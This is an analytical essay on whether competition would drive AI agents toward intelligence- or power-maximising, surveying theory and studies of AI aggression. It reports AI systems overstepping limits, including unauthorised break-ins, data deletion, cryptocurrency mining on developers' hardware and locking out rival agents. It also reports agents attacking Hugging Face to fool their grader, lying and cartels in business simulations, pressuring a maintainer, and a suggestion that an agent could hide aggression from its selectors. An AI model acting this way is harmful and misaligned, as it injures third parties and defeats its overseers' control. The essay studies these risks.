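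Land's stronger argument is about competition. In "Will-to-Think", he imagines some agents deciding to think without restriction while others refuse, and asks "Who's going to win?" He expects an intelligence that works on improving itself to beat one that serves any other goal. Taylor agrees that the thinkers have an advantage, but suspects they may be less ready for combat, at least until they have thought for long enough.

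### What a goal costs in a race

Defenders of Land restated his argument in 2026 and added a reason why agents with other goals would lose. People have a clear enough idea of a paperclip as a piece of bent wire, but an agent with a much deeper understanding of physics would have to keep working out which arrangements of matter still counted as paperclips, and make sure that its successors agreed. A rival without such a goal could put that effort into growth. They also argue that intelligence helps an animal adapt to almost any environment, while a shell or a claw helps it in one kind.

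An agent that spends part of its income on a goal other than growth might fall far behind one that reinvests everything. Suppose an agent's resources double every year if it reinvests all its income. A rival that starts with the same resources but spends a tenth of its income on paperclips grows by only 90% a year. It takes about 44 doublings to get from humanity's present power use to the whole output of the Sun, and after that many years the first agent would have more than nine times as much as its rival.

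A paperclip maximiser that plans ahead has no reason to make paperclips during the race, because it can make far more later if it reinvests everything first. It therefore pursues intelligence just as hard as an agent that values intelligence for its own sake. Its only disadvantage is that it must spend some of its income on keeping its goal intact. If it spends 1%, it will be about a fifth behind after 44 doublings, a gap that a little luck or a better starting position could easily close.

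Small disadvantages matter more in a contest that never ends. Once the two agents hold all the resources between them, each can grow only by taking from the other, and a relative advantage of half a per cent per round compounds into a thousandfold lead after about 1,400 rounds. Land's conclusion therefore depends on the competition lasting a very long time before anyone wins.

The argument also depends on intelligence being an easier goal for an agent to maintain than paperclips, which isn't obvious. An agent that maximises its own intelligence has to decide whether a redesigned successor is still itself and which abilities count as intelligence. A better understanding of minds could cast doubt on its answers, just as a better understanding of physics could cast doubt on what counts as a paperclip.

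### Intelligence or power?

Agents survive competition by holding on to resources and making copies of themselves, and more intelligence isn't always the best way to do that. Sea squirts, for example, have survived even though they digest part of their own brains. An agent that valued thinking for its own sake might keep adding processors when solar panels or defences would do more to hold off its rivals. It would then be at a disadvantage for the same reason as an agent that stopped to make paperclips. It could avoid this by putting off some of its thinking, but a paperclip maximiser could also put off making paperclips.

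Land expects a superintelligence that he calls Pythia. Some writers who dread Pythia accept much of his forecast, but they describe Pythia as maximising power rather than intelligence. They argue that any agent that does less than it can to gain power falls behind others whose influence compounds faster, until power-seeking is the only value left. For them, intelligence matters because it is a very effective way to gain power.

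This seems closer to what competition would reward, but it is less like an intelligence-maximising agent, which would give up power if that made it more intelligent. The goals of intelligence and power may be hard to tell apart while an agent is growing, since a larger computer serves both. They conflict when the agent has to choose between, for example, making a discovery and building a fortress.

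### Goals that shift without converging

Taylor proposes an "obliqueness thesis", on which greater intelligence changes an agent's goals but doesn't lead every agent to the same ones. Taylor thinks this is more accurate than either the orthogonal view, on which an agent can keep the same goals however intelligent it becomes, or the view Land defends and calls diagonal, on which goals converge as intelligence grows.

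Her main reason is that goals don't separate neatly from beliefs. Someone who lives to please the gods has to find another purpose after ceasing to believe in them, and there may be no single correct replacement. An agent whose goal refers to ordinary objects could face the same problem when it learns that the world isn't made of such objects. But two agents that start with different assumptions about a question no evidence or proof could settle can both remain consistent without ever agreeing.

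Taylor guesses intuitively that the truth is only about three degrees from the diagonal, though she admits it's unclear what she is measuring. If she is right, we shouldn't expect a paperclip maximiser to keep exactly the goal it started with. But we shouldn't expect an intelligence maximiser to do so either, since its idea of intelligence would change as it learned more.

### If one agent wins

Competition can't eliminate an agent that has no competitors. An agent with a decisive strategic advantage could stop rivals from arising and then spend its resources on whatever goal it had, such as making paperclips, even if that goal had previously made it slightly less competitive.

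Land's defenders regard this as the hardest case for their view. They reply that a dominant agent couldn't stop thinking, because it would have to watch for new threats, repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for dangers it didn't fully understand. They also find it strange that an agent could be clever enough to take over the world and never notice that its goal was an accident of training.

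These are good reasons to expect the agent to remain intelligent, but it could do so in order to make paperclips. Learning where a goal came from also doesn't give an agent a reason to drop it. Many people know that evolution explains why they love their children, and they go on loving them.

The writers who fear Pythia point out that even a single agent has parts, and that some might gain influence over the others. For example, a planning system rewarded for controlling more computing power might gradually take over from the system that keeps track of what the power is for. But a dominant agent would have a strong reason to prevent this. It could check itself for changes or restore an earlier copy, and the same writers think such defences might work for a very long time.

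Taylor also finds a tension in Land's work. In "Hell-Baked", Land claims that "Darwinian processes have no limits relative to us". Elsewhere he describes a form of government that learns by imitating natural selection internally, so that it can correct its mistakes before outsiders exploit them. Taylor argues that if such a government worked well enough, nobody could gain by breaking away from it, and Darwinian competition would end. Evolution is a slow way to learn compared with deliberate design, and watches appeared only after it had produced people who could design them.

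### Would competition make agents aggressive?

An agent can be ambitious without being violent, but in 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition would make AI systems selfish and eager to dominate. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on some of their traits, and some traits lead to more survival and reproduction than others. Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet these conditions and that natural selection usually produces selfish creatures.

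Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that dogs meet the conditions too. Many breeds are gentle because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and people have controlled it for AI. GPT-4's successor, for example, didn't arise from GPT-4 fighting other language models in the wild and leaving more copies. AI developers also borrow ideas from one another and redesign systems from scratch, whereas natural selection mostly works through small inherited changes.

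Boudry and Friederich think domesticated AIs could still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for their ability to kill. AIs could also "go feral" by copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money. In that case, Boudry and Friederich share Hendrycks's fear, though they note that intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection.

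The hawk-dove model, a standard model from evolutionary biology, shows why control matters. Suppose AI systems meet in pairs over resources worth 20. Two peaceful systems take 10 each. An aggressive system takes everything from a peaceful one. Two aggressive systems fight, and the winner gets 20 while the loser suffers damage of 60, so each loses 20 on average. If systems that do better make more copies, the population settles at one third aggressive. Above that level, fights are so common that peaceful systems do better.

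If the loser can instead restore itself from a backup and loses only 15, aggression is the better strategy whatever the others do, and the peaceful systems die out. But if people impose an average penalty of more than 10 for each aggressive encounter, for example by deleting the system responsible, the aggressive systems die out. If people catch only one offence in five, the penalty for each one they catch has to be more than 50.

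An AI that understood this could hide its aggression from the people choosing which systems to keep. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI must already be selfish, so its deception can't explain how selection made it selfish. They are right about selection, but an intelligence-maximising agent's goal would give it a reason to deceive its developers from the start. This argument relies on instrumental convergence, which Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave aside.

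### What evolution has actually produced

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees that natural selection promotes selfishness and that people select AI for usefulness instead. He therefore expects AI systems to be submissive, and worries more about chatbots that encourage people's delusions than about chatbots that seek power. This is reassuring only if useful systems are also submissive. If people keep the systems that finish the most difficult tasks, those systems may also be good at getting round restrictions.

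His account of evolution creates a different problem for Land. Animals rely on many separate mechanisms to survive and reproduce, rather than calculating how each action will affect their chances. A bitter taste, for instance, makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison can kill it. Hunger, fear, curiosity and attachment respond to other circumstances, and they often conflict. Billions of years of competition have left animals with many drives and no single overriding goal. If AIs competed as animals do, the survivors might have a strong drive to acquire computing power, but they would probably have other drives as well.

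Heylighen goes further and argues that an agent with one overriding goal couldn't cope with the real world. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, has roughly $4 \times 10^{88}$ sequences to consider. An agent that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, sunspots, concrete rot and how its solutions might interfere with one another. People and language models manage because the values they acquired limit what they consider.

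This is a good argument against an agent that examines every possibility, but it doesn't rule out one with a single goal. Chess programs rank positions only by how good they are for winning, and they beat people without examining every sequence of moves. An intelligence maximiser could similarly use experience to decide which plans to consider, then choose the one that would bring the most intelligence.

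Competition can favour cooperation too. *Coopetition in Biology, Economics, and Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2009) describes the history of life as one of increasing cooperation. The mitochondria that supply our cells with energy, for example, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Omohundro thinks two parties can come to cooperate if their goals support each other, if they can avoid getting in each other's way, or if at least one of them cares about the other. An intelligence-maximising agent would never care about anyone else for their own sake, but it could cooperate for either of the other two reasons.

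Cooperation within a group doesn't make the group peaceful towards outsiders. A wolf's cells cooperate extremely well, and the wolf still kills sheep. Taylor suggests that superintelligences might develop something like a shared morality for settling conflicts among themselves, but she doesn't expect it to give humans any special protection.

### Two different reasons for violence

An intelligence-maximising agent uses force only if force brings it more growth than a deal it can trust. An agent that inherited its aggression from successful ancestors might attack even when it would gain more from trade, because aggression benefited those ancestors on average. It needn't want to become more intelligent, or want anything at all. A computer worm, for example, can take over thousands of machines without having any goals.

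Inherited aggression can prevent a fight. An agent that always retaliates, even when doing so harms it, can make threats that others believe. A calculating agent may find this harder, because others know it will back down once retaliation is no longer in its interest. But two agents that always retaliate may be unable to stop a fight that began by accident.

The precautions differ as well. Selection needs a population and usually many generations, so people could prevent it from producing aggression by controlling which AIs make copies and which traits they pass on. Those controls would not stop a single intelligence maximiser that had never had a rival and already had a reason to disable its off switch. Offering that agent a better deal might work while people had something it needed, though such an offer would have no effect on a worm.

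## What AI systems have done in conflicts over resources and control

No AI system is known to be an intelligence-maximising agent, so the evidence comes from systems with other goals. Researchers have trained simple programs to play games in which attacking a rival can benefit the attacker, and have given language models chances to rob, sabotage or starve one another. Since late 2025 AI developers have also reported real incidents. In each case it matters whether the system was trying to become more capable, whether it took anything from another party, and whether it did harm on purpose or as a by-product.

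### Fighting over apples

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment at DeepMind in which pairs of agents learned to play a game called Gathering by trial and error over 40 million steps. An agent gets one point for each apple it picks, and the apple grows back after a fixed delay. An agent can also fire a beam at the other player. Two hits put that player out of the game for a while but earn no points, so the only reason to shoot is to get more apples.

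Suppose an apple appears every ten steps and two equally good players share the harvest, so that each gets one apple every twenty steps. A player that spends five steps attacking its rival misses out on a quarter of an apple. If the rival is then gone for 25 steps, the attacker gains 1.25 extra apples, but if the rival is back after four steps, the attacker gains only 0.2, less than it missed by attacking. When apples grow back faster than one player can pick them, removing the rival gains the attacker nothing.

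The trained agents behaved much as we would expect from this arithmetic. They fired most when apples were scarce and when a hit kept the rival away for a long time. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were more aggressive, as in Harris's maze, where trapping a rival was valuable only to far-sighted agents. But when apples were very plentiful, even the far-sighted agents didn't learn to attack.

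Agents with larger neural networks attacked more in one game, Gathering, but cooperated more in another, Wolfpack. The Gathering result therefore doesn't show that more intelligent agents are more violent in general. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and get a larger reward if both are nearby when one catches it. Leibo and colleagues explain both results by how hard each skill is to learn. Hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. A larger network helped agents learn the harder skill in each game.

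Later work gave more mixed evidence about the value of fighting. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), agents harvest apples and can shoot each other. If they pick too many apples, too few are left to regrow. The agents first learned not to shoot, because it gained them nothing. Then they became so good at harvesting that apples ran short, and shooting became useful. As shooting increased, the total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level, because fewer agents were picking at any one time. When only one of twelve agents could shoot, it took over a small territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more apples than the others.

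In that game, force worked as a crude substitute for property rights, but it isn't the only one. In a similar game in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019), selfish agents depleted the apples, while groups did better when some agents copied how sparingly others harvested. In Gathering, apples return on a fixed timer whatever the players do, so there is nothing to conserve. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which uses Gathering to test strategies written by language models, notes that aggression there wastes time and lowers the total harvest.

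None of these agents could use an apple to become more intelligent. They learned to attack because attacks led to more points, and an agent that got points for computing power would presumably learn to attack for the same reason.

### Language models that could share or kill

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a classic model of agents competing for food. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gained 50 by finding food, and died if it ran out of energy. Masumori and Ikegami told the agents that they could share energy, or attack and kill others to get theirs, but didn't give them any goal, not even survival.

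In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Masumori and Ikegami also ran a version with one sentence added to the instructions, telling the model it was a player in a simulation game. The table shows the share of trials in which agents attacked or shared.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, told it was a game | Shared, told it was a game |
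|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One agent sent its victim this message before attacking: "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." In longer runs with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o often shared and only occasionally attacked. This is consistent with the idea that scarcity leads to violence, but the food supply was not the only difference between the two set-ups.

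Masumori and Ikegami think some models have a genuine survival instinct, learned from human writing. They cite as support that GPT-4o attacked less when it was told the situation was a game. But a model acting out a survival story might also change its behaviour when told this. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition, so GPT-4o probably went from five attacks to one. If telling it that the situation was a game had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 8% of the time.

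They also say that larger models are more aggressive, but the table doesn't really support this, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. In another test, they told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal poison zone. GPT-4o went for it in a third of trials, compared with all of them when the path was safe. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went. Those three put the task ahead of survival, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro had been willing to kill for energy.

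Newer experiments have found self-sacrifice as well as violence. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery and could make their own rules. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the chance that the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points. When there weren't enough fish for everyone, this advantage disappeared, and agents sacrificed others and sometimes themselves. The degree of scarcity and a single sentence in the instructions affected how readily they did so. They were much less inclined to exile anyone if the group had savings.

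*Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities of language models, separates attacks by agents that need resources to survive from attacks by agents that are already secure. This distinction matters because a starving agent that kills for food might stop once it has eaten, whereas an intelligence-maximising agent with no upper limit would still have a use for more resources. Masumori and Ikegami's two-agent test can't be used to distinguish the two kinds of attack, because neither agent ever has enough resources.

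Groups of language models have also done a lot of damage without attacking anyone. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites earlier tests, called GovSim, in which most groups failed to preserve a renewable resource. In an extreme case from an Anthropic experiment, each agent was only trying to get its own work done, but the agents had to get jobs through a computer system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automated requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117.

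### Ordinary work with a tempting shortcut

A model that kills a rival in a simulated desert may behave quite differently in realistic computing tasks. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven such tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. In one task, a cloud service was about to run short of money, and the agent could either ask for a larger budget or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

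The models took some kind of shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about 57 of these runs. They took shortcuts in 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. The rate rose most, by 15.7 percentage points, when the researchers blocked the official procedure so that only the shortcut led to success. Telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect.

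This fits the earlier comparison between trade and seizure. But most runs ended without a violation even when the shortcut was the only way to finish, so most of these models didn't do everything they could to finish their task.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) came closer to testing whether models seek resources for their own sake. The researchers had seven models administer a Linux computer and compared the access and resources each one acquired with what its task required. For instance, an agent asked to create a restricted account for an auditor might also give itself unlimited administrator rights. The experiment covered 2,800 tasks, and in some versions the researchers warned the model that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. AI judges reviewed the results but labelled too much behaviour as power-seeking. After the researchers corrected for this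 using human judgements, the estimated rate of power-seeking was between 0 and about 5%, depending on the model.

An intelligence-maximising agent on the same computer would have a reason to take spare processing power whenever it safely could. The low rates are therefore evidence against such a goal in these models, though a cautious agent might decide that a small test machine wasn't worth the risk of getting caught.

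Tests of what models write, as opposed to what they do, have produced much higher figures. InstrumentalEval (He et al., 2025) is a benchmark of 76 written scenarios involving behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, copying oneself and escaping monitoring. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) ran it on several versions of Qwen3, a family of Chinese models. One version endorsed such behaviour in 81.69% of its answers when the prompt ended with a sentence or two encouraging it to protect its ability to finish the job, and in 2.82% when the ending demanded openness and obedience. Hoscilowicz compared only these two endings, so the result shows how strongly wording can affect a model's answers, but not how the model would answer without either ending.

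Some studies have reported high rates of resistance to shutdown, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that follow-up work attributes much of it to unclear instructions and sensitivity to wording.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the clearest case of AI systems using force against rivals. The researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model access to a shared server and told each to translate the same program into a different programming language. The copies had four hours, and only one could succeed. At first, none of them knew that the others existed.

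All the models tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own software as somebody else's. One Mythos Preview agent considered revoking its rivals' access. It worried that this might harm "real colleagues", but weighed that risk against an endless conflict that would make the system unusable.

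The agents were fighting over control, and hardly at all over resources such as chips or money. Each threatened the others only because their instructions conflicted. They also mistook one another's actions for deliberate obstruction. Some conflicts ended when an agent realised this, apologised in a shared file and proposed a truce.

Anthropic ran 120 of these contests for each model. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. But Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace, and Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly.

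In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a speed contest and adopt the winner's language. The agent using Rust, a fast language, tried to choose measures that looked neutral but would favour Rust. It won, and the other two gave up their assignments. The three agents had in effect solved the commitment problem, which would be much harder for a pair of single-minded maximisers.

Training for competition can also make AI systems hostile in other ways. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's 2026 review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8.

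### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

The incident that looks most like resource-seeking for its own sake involved ROME, an AI agent for programming and other computer work. According to its developers' report, *Let It Flow* (2025), a firewall at Alibaba Cloud detected suspicious traffic from the developers' training servers. They first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the traffic kept recurring, and they found that its timing matched episodes in which an AI agent was running code. The agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and, in at least one case, used the developers' graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency.

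Nobody had asked for this, and the assigned tasks didn't require it. The developers call the events "instrumental side effects" of training by trial and error. This could mean that the agent wanted money as a means to some further end, or that the mining was a stray product of training that served no end. The developers don't mention any plan for the money in their report. They also describe the events both as part of collecting examples from various models and as part of training, so it isn't certain that ROME itself was responsible.

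Even if the agent was deliberately acquiring resources, it wasn't obviously trying to become more intelligent. The mining took processors away from training, which was making the model more capable. An intelligence-maximising agent would have done that only if it expected the money from mining to buy more improvement than the lost training would have brought.

### Attacks on real companies

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into other people's systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to find a secret piece of text, called a flag, on a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but an outside company had misconfigured the exercises and the models were online.

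Claude Mythos 5 went the furthest. It needed an email address, which required a phone number, which required money, so it tried to use payment accounts and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service. It then published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. These steps formed a chain of instrumental goals, and the final goal was a flag in a training exercise.

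Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloading users' data and deleting records. It had identified the company as real but treated the attack as part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it identified its target as real, although it carried on in most reruns.

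In all four cases, Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they were doing. It blames recklessness and biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so about 30% of the time, and always after stating that the situation was simulated.

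Poor isolation can't explain every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 was intentionally given internet access in separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Anderson reports that the model pressured a volunteer maintainer of open-source software to accept malicious code. It needed the volunteer's approval for the change and tried to get it through manipulation.

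In the largest incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had made contact without permission and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how to fool the program grading their tests. Many had been given tasks they could not complete honestly. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but thought it would help their peers. Some risked failing their own test to gather information for the group, which an agent that valued only its own success would have no reason to do.

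Anderson expects groups like this to become more ambitious. He argues that an agent with a large goal has more reason to recruit others because it needs more help, and that if developers keep shutting groups down, the most persistent ones will survive. This applies the argument from selection to goals that spread from agent to agent. He admits that the Hugging Face case gives his argument mixed support, because the group never moved on from trying to pass its tests.

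His review also covers an espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group divided its work into innocent-looking pieces and had Claude carry them out. The hackers alone chose the goal, so such cases are weak evidence of what an AI would do with a goal of its own. But they show that an AI can take part in an attack without any one copy of it seeing the whole plan.

Set side by side, the main cases look like this:

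| Case | What the system was after | What it took or denied to others | Was the harm chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Apples | Apples the rival would have picked | Yes, in that training rewarded attacks |
| Two starving agents | Energy to stay alive, by some agents' own account | Energy and the other agent's life | Yes |
| GovSim | A harvest | Future harvests | Mostly a by-product |
| Three agents on one server | Completing its assignment | Access to the server | Yes |
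| Cryptocurrency mining | Unknown | The developers' computing time | Unclear |
| Claude's security exercises | A flag | Access, login details and data | Break-ins chosen; damage to real victims often disregarded |
| Hugging Face | A pass mark | Access and information | Yes |

### Role-play, wording and the assigned task

Language models learn from enormous amounts of fiction, so a model in a survival scenario may simply be continuing the story. In *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), Claude agents believed they were sharing a limited stock with others, so they took as little as possible and went bankrupt. In fact the stock always refilled, and nobody's behaviour affected anyone else. The agents acted out a dilemma that existed only in the description and ignored the one real danger, insolvency. Role-play could presumably also lead a model to kill needlessly.

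Role-play is a weaker explanation for the real break-ins. Mythos 5 kept saying that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first accepted this explanation. The researchers then edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real and reran the model from that point. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Even if a system is role-playing, its break-ins on the real internet still have real victims.

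The wording of the prompts doesn't fully explain the harmful behaviour either. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) tested models facing a threat to their survival with a list of possible actions that included risky ones, with the risky options removed, and with no list at all. The models behaved badly about as often in each version. Masumori and Ikegami also got similar results when they replaced "attack and kill" with milder phrases. But these prompts still put the models in danger, so they don't show how often models would behave this way without a threat.

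The systems' pursuit of their assigned tasks explains the most cases. It fits the Hugging Face attack, the security exercises, the fight over the server and the jump in rule-breaking when Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the honest route. Some tests make violence part of the task. In the game used in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), for example, a player can win by eliminating everyone else. The mining incident is the main exception, because the task didn't call for mining.

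The behaviour is still relevant to instrumental convergence under this explanation, because Omohundro predicted that a chess robot would steal and disable its opponents while just trying to do its job. The incidents confirm that AI systems sometimes do this for goals as trivial as a test score, but not that they do it reliably or keep acquiring resources after the task is finished. An intelligence-maximising agent would differ from these systems mainly in having a task that never finishes.

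A better test for that kind of agent would offer a model extra computing power that was useless for its assignment and see whether it took any. The test would also need to check whether the model still sought more after succeeding. Azarm and colleagues' experiment has some of these features. As a further check, the researchers explicitly told models to seek power, and the judges detected the power-seeking every time. So it may be fairly easy to make a model act for a while as if it wanted power. But Hoscilowicz could turn most of that behaviour on or off by changing the end of a prompt, and an agent with a fixed final goal wouldn't give up that goal because somebody added a sentence.
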